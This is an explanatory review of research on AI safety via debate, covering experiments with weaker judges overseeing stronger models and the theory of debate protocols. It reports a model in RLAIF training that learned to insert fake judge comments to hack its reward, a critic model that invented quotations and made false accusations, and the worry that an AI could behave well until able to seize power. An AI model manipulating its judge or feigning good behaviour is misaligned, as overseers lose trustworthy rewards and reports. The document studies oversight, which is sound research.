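The plan's last major assumption is approximate continuity, which means that general AI abilities will grow fairly smoothly as developers add computing power, data and research effort. Progress could still be very fast in calendar time, for example if AI systems took over much of the research. Shah and colleagues cite one study that predicted scores on broad tests across a tenfold increase in computing power, with errors of up to 20 percentage points. Another predicted average performance on 17 tasks to within one point, using a twentieth of the final model's computing power.

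If the assumption holds, a developer can test its safety methods on each generation of models and correct them before the next. The methods only have to work for the abilities that developers can foresee over the next few steps, not for AI of any strength.

One reader of the paper rejected this reasoning for debate, arguing that no result from current systems could show that debate would keep working with far more capable ones. Even if refuting a lie is easier than telling one today, the reader argued, that might not last. The reader also thought the method was circular, because it seemed to need debaters that already aimed to find the truth.

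In the discussion, the author replied that debate needs models capable enough to play well, in a game designed so that honesty is a winning move, but doesn't require anyone to give them the goal of being truthful. The author conceded that what models learn in practice can differ from the ideal play that the theorems describe.

Shah partly agrees with the objection about evidence from current models. In *Rohin Shah on AGI safety*, where he gives his own views and not the company's, he recalls that he first worried about AI systems whose arguments people would struggle to follow. Current systems mostly don't pose that problem, so he doesn't regard success with them as much evidence about future ones. He does think researchers can start working on the difficulty of oversight now and improve their methods as models advance. Those methods will eventually have to carry over from AI that is too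 weak to seize power to AI that is strong enough. An AI that recognised this transition could behave well until it was strong enough to seize power.

In *rohinmshah's shortform*, he argues that this step is much smaller than the one from Google's Gemini 3 model to superintelligence. He thinks the plan's defences against misalignment could work even for superintelligence, though he expects unforeseen problems.

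Shah's reply makes gradual testing reasonable, but it doesn't show that debate will pass the tests. The reply also depends on experiments in which debate could visibly fail, and Shah and colleagues acknowledge that these are hard to design. Researchers can hide information from a judge, but a superhuman AI would probably also reason better than its judge and be more persuasive. They can use a weak language model as the judge, but it may follow arguments so poorly that its verdicts are mostly noise, and the gap between two models may not resemble the gap between a person and a superhuman AI. Theory matters so much to the plan partly because theorems about debate don't depend on how capable current models are, although they have their own assumptions.

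## Do debates help weaker judges reach correct answers?

Debates sometimes help weaker judges reach correct answers. Judges have gained most when the debaters had information the judge lacked, or when a critic was much better than the judge at spotting wrong answers. In other experiments debate made no difference, and in a few it made judges less accurate.

### Debate compared with what?

A judge's score after a debate means little without a baseline, and different baselines explain some of the disagreement between studies. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, compared most of the conditions that later researchers have used. (LLMs are large language models.)

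| Condition | Who argues | Who chooses the side |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | Nobody | Does not apply |
| Consultancy | One AI, which the judge can question | The experimenter, who assigns the wrong answer half the time |
| Debate | Two AIs | The experimenter, who gives each AI a different answer |
| Open consultancy | One AI | The AI |
| Open debate | Two AIs | One AI chooses, and the other must oppose it |

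Consultancy is an easy baseline to beat. It represents a bad case of training on human ratings, in which a model argues for its output and the rater cannot tell whether it is right. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the NYU researcher Julian Michael recalls an AI judge that believed the consultant about 90% of the time. Such a judge is right in about 90% of the cases where the consultant argues for the correct answer and about 10% of the others. If the consultant argues for the correct answer half the time, the judge is right about 50% of the time overall, which is no better than chance.

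If the consultant instead chooses its side and picks the correct answer 80% of the time, the same credulous judge will be right 74% of the time, even though it is no better at judging. Open consultancy is therefore a harder baseline for debate to beat. It is also more realistic, since a developer would normally train a model on answers the model chose.

### The experiments of 2024

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) reported the largest gains. The debaters could read a story that the judge could not see. Non-expert human judges answered 60% of questions correctly on their own, 78% after consultancy and 88% after debate. For AI judges, the figures were 48%, 54% and 76%.

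The debaters could quote the story, and a software tool confirmed which quotations were genuine. Kenton and colleagues point out that in Khan's data the quotations alone helped judges more than quotations and arguments together, and that extra rounds of debate did not help. Much of the gain may therefore have come from judges seeing parts of the story.

Kenton's team at Google DeepMind tested whether the result held more widely. They took 128 questions from each of nine tasks and made about five million calls to language models. In three tasks, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not. Five others, on mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge, had no hidden material. The ninth combined text with images. The debaters were Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Debates lasted three rounds, and in each round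 each debater used the most persuasive of four drafts.

Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy across the tasks. When the article was hidden from them, all but the weakest judge, Gemma 7B, were also more accurate with debate than alone. But every judge did best when it could read the article. When nothing was hidden, only GPT-3.5 did clearly better with debate than alone. Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no reliable difference, and the weakest and strongest judges were more accurate without debate. The strongest judge was the same model as the debaters, so its result is limited evidence of how well weak judges can oversee strong systems.

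The researchers also read 24 debates in which the strongest judge had chosen the wrong answer. On a logic task, the judge's faulty reasoning caused 11 of the 12 failures, often after the honest debater had identified the flaw in the other side's argument. This was part of the evidence for the team's view that the judges, rather than the arguments, were limiting how well debate worked.

Debate looked better when the AIs could choose their answers. In open consultancy, judges tended to accept the AI's choice whether it was right or wrong. In open debate, they caught many more of the wrong choices but also rejected more of the right ones. Overall accuracy was about the same in both when nothing was hidden, but lower in open debate when the article was hidden. A developer might still prefer open debate for training, because rewarding a wrong answer teaches the model to repeat it.

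These debaters had already been trained to be honest, which may have made them poor liars and given the honest side an unrealistic advantage. The same difficulty helped end an attempt at NYU to have non-programmers judge arguments about code. According to *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem*, the main reason was that GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus would not argue competently for wrong answers to easy questions.

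Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained a model to win debates, which made judges four percentage points more accurate. Training a consultant to be more persuasive produced no such gain. This was early evidence that competition could make persuasion more useful to judges, though the effect was small and the task again relied on a text that judges could not see.

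### When both debaters are wrong

By 2026 researchers had stronger models and could let them write their own answers. That February, *Inference-time generative debates on coding and reasoning tasks for scalable oversight* (Elasky and Nakasako, 2026) reported mostly negative results from such debates. The tasks were programming problems and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from examples. The weaker GPT-5-nano judged debates by GPT-5-mini, and Qwen3-4B judged debates by Qwen3-8B. In one format two models each proposed a solution, and in the other one model proposed a solution and a second criticised it. The judge could see the problem and could decide that both proposers were right or that both were wrong.

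Elasky and Nakasako compared debate with a matching form of consultancy, in which the participants chose their own answers but did not respond to each other. They also tested judges who saw the proposed solutions without any arguments. Across 16 combinations of task, models, format and method of choosing speeches, debate did worse than consultancy in 11, tied in four and did better in one. Judges benefited from seeing a stronger model's answer, but in nearly every condition they did at least as well with the solutions alone as when they also read the arguments.

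Debate reduced the judge's accuracy most when both solutions were wrong. On the programming problems, GPT-5-nano gave the correct verdict in 62% of these cases after consultancy but only 11% after debate. Elasky and Nakasako suggest that a judge who sees two confident debaters answering each other's objections concludes that one of them must be right. This failure is serious because oversight is most needed when the AI is wrong. The average results are less informative because both GPT-5-mini proposers were right on 82% of the programming problems, which left debate little room to help.

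Debate's only win came on the puzzles, when one model proposed a solution and each speaker used the best of four candidate speeches. Picking the best speech raised the GPT judge's accuracy after debate from 72.6% to 80.1%, while its accuracy after consultancy fell from 78.0% to 75.0%. On programming, the same method slightly favoured consultancy. Better debating may help on hard problems, but one favourable result out of 16 is weak evidence.

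### A critic who is free to agree

Three months later, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reported much better results from a different game. One model proposes a solution, and a critic, played by the same model, agrees or disagrees with it. After two rounds of speeches, a weaker judge decides whether the solution is correct. The main baseline is open consultancy, in which the proposer defends its solution without a critic. The experiment tested five pairs of models on 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to ARC-AGI.

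They scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to identifying correct and incorrect solutions. If a proposer was right 60.8% of the time, a judge that approved every solution would have an accuracy of 60.8% but a macro-F1 of only 0.378. On this measure, debate beat open consultancy by 14 to 16 points with three of the five pairs and made no reliable difference with the other two. One of the gains shrank from 14.0 to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions.

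In June, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal added mathematics problems, which brought the number of comparisons to eight. Their paper, *When does debate help a weak judge*, also gives results for plain accuracy.

| Task | Debater and judge | Solution only, macro-F1 | Open consultancy, macro-F1 | Debate, macro-F1 | Accuracy, debate minus consultancy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.906 | +10.8 |
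| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.773 | +10.9 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 | +7.6 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.791 | +1.3 (unclear) |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.739 | +0.6 (unclear) |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 | +2.5 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 | +5.0 |
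| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 | +1.5 (unclear) |

Julian Michael had objected that macro-F1 can favour a judge with balanced verdicts even if it is guessing, and the accuracy figures address this. The improvement is real in five of the eight comparisons, but smaller in accuracy than in macro-F1.

The table also shows that consultancy sometimes lowered the judge's score. In mathematics, the gpt-oss judge scored 0.682 after consultancy and 0.746 after debate, but 0.750 when it saw only the solution. Debate did better than consultancy there because one-sided advocacy lowered the judge's score, while debate barely changed it. Judges scored clearly higher with debate than with the solution alone in four of the eight rows.

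In the May experiment, most of the benefit came from rejecting wrong solutions. Elasky and colleagues think debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checks the critic's objection instead of just summarising it. On the programming problems, the gpt-oss judge showed some checking in 82% of its correct verdicts after consultancy, but in only 31% after debate. The judges that benefited from debate checked the claims in about 90% of cases or more. This explanation is plausible, but it is based on only five pairs of models and others have yet to test it.

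In their June results for the stronger Qwen pair, the judge's recall (the share of cases it identified correctly) was 87.5% when the critic was right and 46.6% when the critic was wrong. Elasky and colleagues concluded that the judges were probably often rubber-stamping the critic's opinion. Hard questions are likely to mislead both critic and judge, so the gap may overstate the critic's influence.

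A judge who copies a better-informed critic becomes more accurate as long as the critic is honest. These critics could agree with the proposer, and nobody had trained them to win. Michael objected that this made the game non-adversarial and no different from giving a grader extra help. That limits what the game can show about safety, because a debater who gains from misleading the judge might behave very differently.

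### People changed their minds more than models did

Carro, Mester and colleagues (October 2026) tested both people and AI models as judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They wrote 100 pairs of claims, one true and one false, about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, who each had three turns of up to 100 words. They recruited 507 people online and divided them among five conditions. About half of these people started with a false belief about their topic.

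Among people who judged the claim under debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. In a separate group, accuracy went from 51.3% before consultancy to 48.8% after it. When people read a debate and then answered a different question on the same topic, 58.4% were right, which is not reliably better than chance.

The human result is encouraging but weaker than the 16-point rise suggests. Judging from the percentages, about 92 people were in the main debate group and about 80 in the consultancy group. With a group that small, the debate group's final accuracy of 57.6% has a margin of error of about plus or minus ten points, so it may have been no better than guessing. The debate group also started ten points lower than the consultancy group and had more room to improve. Carro and colleagues have decent evidence that debate corrected people's mistakes, but much weaker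 evidence that people do better after debate than after consultancy.

Combining answers seemed to help. When the researchers pooled the verdicts of small groups and gave more weight to confident people, accuracy rose from 45.8% before debate to 65.3% afterwards. Letting people discuss the debate added no benefit. The researchers calculated these scores from judgments they had already collected, so the result needs to be tested on new data.

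The AI results were more mixed than the paper's title suggests. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, although chance could explain that change. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Some models that the researchers had instructed to hold certain beliefs also improved after debate. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, rose from 50.3% to 60.1%.

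The leading models had probably learned many of the facts already, so they had less to gain from the debates. Even after the debates, people were far less accurate than the models. Because the human and AI judges had such different starting points, the results do not show that people are generally better at judging debates. The researchers also wrote the claims themselves without having experts check them, and the questions depended more on facts than on long chains of reasoning.

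### Why the studies disagree

Debate most clearly helps judges who lack information the debaters can supply. Khan's judges had no access to the story, and the people in Carro's study lacked specialist knowledge. When the judge already has the relevant facts, the debaters have to improve its reasoning, which current models do less reliably.

A large gap in ability between debaters and judge can help or hurt, depending on what the judge lacks. Neither Gemma 7B in Kenton's study nor Qwen3-4B in Elasky's gained anything from the debates, perhaps because they could not follow or check the arguments. The people in Carro's study also knew much less than the debaters, yet they improved. A person may be able to follow an explanation of an unfamiliar technology, while a small model may know more facts but reason poorly about them. This would explain why ranking models on a single scale from "weak"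 to "strong" predicts the results badly, though no study has tested this explanation directly.

The rules of a debate also affect how well it works. Elasky and Nakasako later dropped their two-proposer format, which did badly in February, because it gave neither model much reason to examine the other's solution. The proposer-critic game gives the second model the clear job of critiquing the first model's solution, and allows it to agree when it finds nothing wrong.

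Extra rounds of argument have added little. Khan and Kenton both found no benefit from more rounds, and in Elasky's proposer-critic game all the improvement came from the critic's opening statement. One input that makes a program fail may be enough to show that the program is faulty, without the long chain of replies that the 2018 proposal relies on. These experiments have mostly tested the value of a second opinion, and offer little evidence about long debates over problems too large for a judge to check.

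### Dividing the work between people and AI

Google DeepMind has also studied whether people and AI raters can correct each other's mistakes. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) compared how accurately each fact-checked 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers. The AI rater, which could search the web, was right 87.7% of the time. Individual people were right 75.1% of the time, and the majority vote of several people was right 80.6% of the time.

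The AI could also estimate fairly well how likely it was to be right. On the 280 sentences where it was least sure, it was right 60.5% of the time, while the human majority was right 71.3%. Giving people those sentences and leaving the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. When people could also see the web pages and quotations the AI had found, but not its conclusions, overall accuracy reached 91.3%.

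In one of the ten experimental conditions, a simple debate, raters saw two AI reports, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was not. They did no better than raters without help, and worse than those who saw only the evidence. The debate did not make raters trust the AI too much when it was wrong, but it also did not help them when the AI was right. This was a weak version of debate, because the reports were long and nobody had trained the model to argue both sides.

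The best form of help, showing raters the AI's evidence, also stopped making a reliable difference as they gained practice. Individual raters without help later reached 82.7% on the full set of sentences, and showing them the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them worse. The 91.3% figure may be partly due to practice, because many of the raters in that experiment could have taken part in earlier ones. The researchers had also chosen the confidence cut-off using the same sentences on which they measured the improvement.

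In a larger follow-up, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) found that the approach did not transfer easily. They collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items, including questions about deceptive answers, unsafe actions by AI agents and bias. Rishub Jain, one of the Google study's two lead authors, directed the work at Sampura Research, and Konstantinos Voudouris of AISI was among the senior authors.

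Small groups of people were right 62.5% of the time, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was right 65.3% of the time. They made different mistakes, so a perfect method for choosing between their answers would have reached 78.0%. The methods the team tried did slightly worse on average than using the better of the two sources.

Help from the AI made people's mistakes more like the AI's. On questions that Claude Sonnet got wrong, people were right 36.7% of the time without help, but only 20.6% of the time when they chose from a list of answers that Sonnet suggested. Neither form of help in this study was a debate, but debate experiments that report only average accuracy could miss a similar effect, because a judge can improve on average while getting worse at catching the errors that matter most.

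### What happens when models learn from the verdicts

Most of these studies measure how often a judge is right about a fixed set of arguments. But a model trained on the judge's verdicts will also learn whatever tricks fool the judge, so a judge that is 90% accurate at the start of training may be much less accurate after thousands of steps.

Google DeepMind tested this in August 2026 in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026). RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI's ratings supply the reward. The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. In the debate version, one copy of the model, called Alice, wrote a solution, and another, called Bob, criticised it. The judge then gave eight independent verdicts. If six favoured Alice, Alice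 received a reward of 0.75 and Bob received 0.25. In the baseline, the judge rated Alice's solution without seeing any criticism. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

The baseline model soon learned to manipulate the judge. Its rewards rose while its answers became less accurate, and it began to insert comments written to look as if they came from the judge or the critic. By 60% of the way through training, almost every solution contained such comments. With debate, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the model's accuracy held up after its peak.

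Debate raised the best accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%, closing about 45% of the gap to a model trained on the correct answers, which reached 77.3%. This rise is modest, but it matters more that accuracy lasted as training continued, because a developer without an answer key would not know when to stop.

The training also showed that a critic can easily win dishonestly. In early trials with no limit on length, Bob wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long arguments. The researchers fixed this by limiting him to between 50 and 150 words, but the limit also prevented him from fully explaining subtle errors. With a weaker judge, he invented quotations from Alice's solution and made false accusations. He was told to confirm correct solutions but still attacked them, because he earned rewards only when Alice lost. Alice still became better at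 mathematics, but Bob was far from the truthful debater that training was meant to produce under the 2018 proposal.

A rebuttal from Alice helped when the judge was weak, making this one of the few experiments in which a longer debate was beneficial. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026) reports a similar result on two of its three tasks. In place of training a model, which takes more compute, the researchers generated many solutions and criticisms for 28 questions and selected the ones that the judge scored most favourably for each side. Adding a critic usually made the selected solutions more accurate, but choosing stronger criticisms barely improved accuracy further.

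In 2026, Kenton and colleagues concluded instead that training both sides was essential, because a critic that did not learn alongside Alice gave results no better than the baseline. The two findings may be compatible. Selecting from a fixed pool of answers cannot reproduce a trick that a model learns on one problem and then uses on thousands of others, and only a critic that keeps learning has a chance of countering such a trick.

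Debate training worked less well in a concurrent study by Wells and colleagues (2026), also on mathematics. Kenton and colleagues say that the model's answers improved but the critic increasingly exploited the judge with false objections. They suspect that the model had already nearly mastered its problems, which left less for honest training to improve.

Mathematics is also an unusually favourable subject because every problem has a definite answer. The tasks that most need oversight include judging a research plan or weighing conflicting values, where it is harder to tell a sound argument from a flattering or merely plausible one. Researchers cannot simply repeat the experiment on these tasks, because they have no answer key. In mathematics, they recognised that the baseline had failed by comparing its rising rewards with the correct answers, without which the rising rewards would have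 looked like progress.

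## What do the mathematical results about debate guarantee?

The mathematical results guarantee that honesty is the best strategy in certain debate games if human judgement is reliable and the argument has a suitable structure. They don't guarantee that training will produce debaters that use this strategy. Unlike the experiments, though, they don't depend on having questions whose correct answers are already known.

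Most of the theory since 2018 tries to extend the original theorem to debaters with limited computing power.

### Cross-examination

Cross-examination, which Barnes and colleagues introduced to deal with ambiguous words, also makes debate more powerful in theory. Suppose Alice claims that she can colour a map of 2 to the power 1,000 regions with three colours so that no two neighbouring regions match. The map is too large for her to write the colouring down. In an ordinary debate, Bob names two neighbours and Alice gives their colours. She can always name two different ones, even if her claim is false, because the debate follows a single path and she never has to colour those regions again.

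With cross-examination, Bob asks one copy of Alice about the first region and another about the second. Neither copy knows what Bob asked the other, so Alice needs a fixed colour for every region. If no valid colouring exists, any fixed set of choices gives some pair of neighbours the same colour. Bob can ask about that pair, and the judge only has to compare the two colours.

This extends the range of problems that debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems with exponentially long solutions. The debaters still need unlimited computing power, because Alice has to know the colouring and Bob has to find the bad pair. A developer can make the copies by running the same language model again with the earlier messages removed.

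### Doubly-efficient debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced doubly-efficient debate in 2023. In this form of debate, the honest side runs in polynomial time and the judge does far less work than either debater. The honest side still has the advantage over an opponent with unlimited computing power.

In the simplest version, one debater, Alice, writes out her whole argument. The other, Bob, names one step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If the argument has 1,000 steps, Bob checks all of them, so he will find any false one. Obfuscation fails because each step must be simple enough for a person to judge, and the theorem assumes that the debaters can predict what a person would say. In a debate about a contract, for example, human raters would read only a few sentences of it, however long it was.

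The theorem treats human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers questions without revealing how. Earlier results in complexity theory let a weak computer check the work of a single powerful one it doesn't trust, but they require an exact description of every step in the calculation. Nobody has such a description of human judgement, and the main results of this kind fail when the calculation has to consult a black box. The theorem therefore uses two debaters, whose competition makes up for the missing description.

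People also disagree with one another, so the main theorem lets the oracle's answers vary at random. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a research review on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice leaves out one study because of a flaw in its method. She only has to estimate what share of people would agree that the flaw is real, say three quarters. If Bob objects, the judge asks a sample of raters. Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to her estimate.

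Small errors in such estimates can add up over a long argument. The theorem therefore assumes a limit, K, on how strongly the conclusion depends on the individual judgements. If K is 5 and every probability is within 0.001 of the true one, the probability of the conclusion changes by less than 0.005. The number of human judgements the judge needs grows with the square of K, but not with the length of the argument.

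The number of answers the judge collects can still be large even though it doesn't grow. When K is 1, the published protocol requires millions of answers about the disputed step, because the judge must detect an error of about 1 part in 600 in Alice's estimate. Even then, the theorem guarantees the honest side only a 60% chance of winning, though repeating the debate and taking a majority vote can raise it. The constants in such proofs are often much larger than necessary, so a practical version might need far fewer answers. The team also used Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs, to check a version of the proof with different constants.

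A more serious limitation is that the argument must exist in a form that a person could check in full, given enough time. For example, a programmer would have to document why every piece of code works, in enough detail to answer any objection in advance. But the 2018 proposal was meant to handle arguments too large to write down.

### Prover-estimator debate, round by round

The prover-estimator protocol tries to restore that promise without letting obfuscated arguments win. Brown-Cohen and colleagues published it in 2025 and corrected it in July 2026, because the original main theorem contained an error in the definition of stability. Three new co-authors found the error and fixed it. In the corrected version, a debate goes like this:

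1. Alice, the prover, says whether the main claim is true. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that it is. Alice's opening reward is larger, on average, the more probability Bob puts on her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
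4. Bob's new probabilities imply a probability for the claim above. If this differs from his earlier figure in the direction Alice predicted, she earns a reward proportional to the gap. If it differs in the other direction, she loses that amount.
5. Alice picks one subclaim, and they repeat the process with Bob's probability for it.
6. At the bottom level, the judge decides whether the remaining claim is true. Alice gains or loses according to the gap between the verdict and Bob's probability.

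The game between Alice and Bob is zero-sum, and later rounds count for more than earlier ones. In older versions of recursive debate, Bob had to find the flaw in an argument by choosing which subclaim to attack. Here, Alice instead has to find a mistake in Bob's probabilities.

Suppose the main claim is that a drug works, which is true if at least two of three studies are sound. All three are sound, and Alice says that the drug works. The judge can check one study. The weights are 1/4 for the opening reward, 1/2 for the consistency check and 1 for the judge's verdict. The table shows Alice's average reward under three strategies for Bob.

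| | Bob is honest | Bob lies throughout | Bob lies, then tells the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob's probability that the drug works | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Bob's probability that each study is sound | 1 | 0.29 | 1 |
| Alice's opening reward | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Alice's reward for inconsistency | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Alice's reward from the judge's verdict | 0 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Alice's total | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.45 |

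Bob reduces Alice's opening reward by giving the drug a probability of only 0.2, but he then has to give probabilities for the studies too. If he treats the studies as independent and gives each a 0.29 probability of being sound, the chance that at least two are sound is about 0.2, which matches his first answer. Alice then picks any study and says that 0.29 is too low. The judge finds the study sound, and she earns the difference between 1 and 0.29, which is 0.71.

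If Bob instead admits that all three studies are sound, his new figures imply that the drug certainly works. That probability is 0.8 higher than the one he first gave, and Alice earns half of the difference. Bob loses least by being honest from the start. Because the weights grow, any loss he avoids by lying early leads to a larger loss later, when his probabilities are compared with the truth.

### Why an obfuscated argument stops paying

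Now suppose Alice is the liar. She claims that all ten coins in a bag are genuine. Both debaters have weighed the bag and know that exactly one coin is counterfeit, but neither knows which. The judge can test one coin. Under the older rules, Bob would have to choose which coin to test, and he would lose nine times out of ten.

Under the new rules, Bob gives Alice's claim a probability of 0, so she gets no opening reward. He then says that exactly one coin is counterfeit and that each has a 0.9 chance of being genuine. This is consistent with his first answer, so she earns nothing at this step either. She picks a coin and says that 0.9 is too low. Nine times out of ten the coin is genuine and she gains 0.1, but otherwise she loses 0.9. Her average gain is zero, as it would be if she said that 0.9 was too high.

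If Alice had admitted that the bag contained a counterfeit, she would have earned 0.25. She can profit from a false argument only if she knows more than Bob about where the flaw is.

In a real obfuscated argument, the debaters lack computing power rather than a physical test. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a number that is the product of two very large primes. Both debaters can quickly check that the number isn't prime, but finding its factors may be infeasible. Alice can claim that the number is prime, divide the possible factors into ranges and deny that any range contains one. Bob can spread his doubt across the ranges, as he did with the coins.

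The theorem guarantees that for every strategy Alice might use, Bob has a strategy that gives probabilities she can't, on average, distinguish from the truth in any way that earns her a reward. If she answers 70% of questions correctly, Bob can limit her average reward to about 70% of what she could have earned by always being right. This half of the guarantee protects against false answers, and the main theorem doesn't require stability for it.

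Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe Bob's effort as comparable to Alice's, but that holds only if each claim is split into a few subclaims. Their bound on his computation includes a factor of 512 for three subclaims and more than a billion for ten. Because this is an upper bound, Bob may often need less computation, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

The proof also doesn't provide a way to train Bob. It uses a procedure that starts with even odds on every possibility and corrects the odds whenever Alice could tell them apart from the truth. Nobody could run this procedure, because every correction requires knowing the true answers. It serves only to show that a suitable Bob exists and isn't too large.

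The guarantee also requires Bob to be similar to Alice. In the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's announcement of the protocol, a reader asked what would happen if Alice knew where the flaw was and Bob didn't. Irving replied that in the theory, both debaters have the same methods for working things out, as if they were the same model or similar ones. He agreed that a much stronger Alice could make arguments that Bob couldn't handle.

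### Stability

An honest Alice can lose this game even when she is right. Suppose that all ten coins are genuine, but Bob behaves as before, insisting that one unknown coin is counterfeit. Alice picks a coin, the judge finds it genuine, and she receives 0.1. An honest Bob would have conceded 0.25, so Bob gains by lying. With 100 coins she would receive only 0.01, barely more than she would get for an obfuscated argument.

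Her claim depends on every coin, and an argument of 100 independent steps that must all hold has the same weakness. If each step has a probability of 0.99, the conclusion has a probability of about 0.37, compared with about 0.90 if each step has a probability of 0.999. Few people could tell whether a given step's probability is 0.99 or 0.999, yet that difference determines whether the conclusion is likely to be true.

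Stability excludes arguments like this. Its definition uses a number, ρ (rho), to limit how much errors can grow from one level to the next. If each subclaim has at most a 1% chance of being wrong, the claim above must have at most a ρ% chance of being wrong. The same proportion must hold for errors of any size, however the errors are related. For 100 steps that must all hold, ρ is 100, because each step can have only a 1% chance of being false even when it is certain that one of them is.

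A conclusion based on the majority of studies is much more stable. Suppose two thirds of all studies find that a drug works. A quarter of those studies, or a sixth of the total, would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are. If each study has a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a 4% chance of being wrong.

The corrected theorem guarantees an honest Alice a minimum reward only if she has a stable argument and can correctly answer every subclaim in it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that stability is a reasonable requirement when people make fuzzy judgements. They accept that it excludes some correct arguments, and suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean and debate the less precise ones.

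Beth Barnes, who helped identify the problem of obfuscated arguments, admired the mathematics but thought that the protocol didn't solve her examples. She already accepted that a judge could be safe by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated. For her, the hard part was accepting the honest arguments among them. She and Irving agreed that the paper shouldn't greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscation is a problem for methods that split up arguments.

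The theorem's usefulness therefore depends on how many important questions have stable arguments, which nobody has measured. In 2025 Brown-Cohen and Irving suggested building stable arguments from several independent pieces of evidence, so that one mistake would not decide the outcome. They also asked whether a judge can tell if the pieces really are independent. Three studies that rely on the same faulty data would give much less protection than they seemed to.

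### A stronger guarantee for the same problems

In October 2026, some of the same researchers published a simpler protocol for stable arguments in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). Alice splits a claim into subclaims and says which are true. If Bob shows that her argument is too sensitive to errors, she loses immediately. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random, weighted by how much each one matters, and the debate continues from there. The judge checks the last claim.

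Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 studies support her. If the majority is actually against her, at least 17 of those 66 must be false, so Bob can pick one at random, without knowing which are false, and find a false one about a quarter of the time. If the debate has three such levels, he catches her with a probability of at least 1 in 64. Running the debate just under 300 times would catch her with 99% probability, whereas checking every branch would mean examining about 970,000 claims.

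The guarantee is stronger than the one for prover-estimator debate in two ways. It applies to each question separately, not to an average over many questions. Honesty is also a dominant strategy, so each debater does best by following the honest rules whatever the other does. Prover-estimator debate has a weaker kind of equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy first and Bob then finds the best reply. His reply may depend on her strategy in complicated ways, which probably makes it harder to learn.

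The drawback is the same as before. If Alice correctly says that 50 of the 99 studies support her, a mistake about one of those 50 would change the result, so Bob can reject her argument as too sensitive.

Li and colleagues also prove that no other protocol of this general type can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box. If the best argument has d levels, each with sensitivity ρ, Bob and the judge together must consult human judgement roughly ρ^d times, counting Bob's own predictions of what a person would say. The need for stable arguments therefore extends beyond one particular game. To handle less stable arguments, researchers would need to assume something more about human judgement or about the debaters.

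Some tasks may not need a second debater. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that debate assumes equally capable models, one of which is truthful. They show how a judge can check a single untrusted AI when the result would stay the same even if a small share of the human answers were wrong. If up to 1% of the answers can be wrong without changing the result, the judge has to check on the order of 100 of them. This condition is close to stability, but the method requires a complete description of the calculation in advance, whereas debaters can divide up a question as they go. It works for a narrower set of tasks than debate, and other researchers have proved that no such method works for every calculation that queries a black box.

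### How much the judge must read

Human attention is limited, so it matters how much of a debate the judge has to read. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, February 2026) measures this as the number of bits, or single yes-or-no symbols, that the judge must inspect.

The method uses a very simple form of cross-examination. Alice writes down the result of every step in a calculation, and Bob points to one that he says is wrong. If the calculation has a million steps, the judge reads about 20 bits to identify Bob's step, then three more bits for the step's result and its two inputs. Doubling the length of the calculation adds one bit to the total the judge reads.

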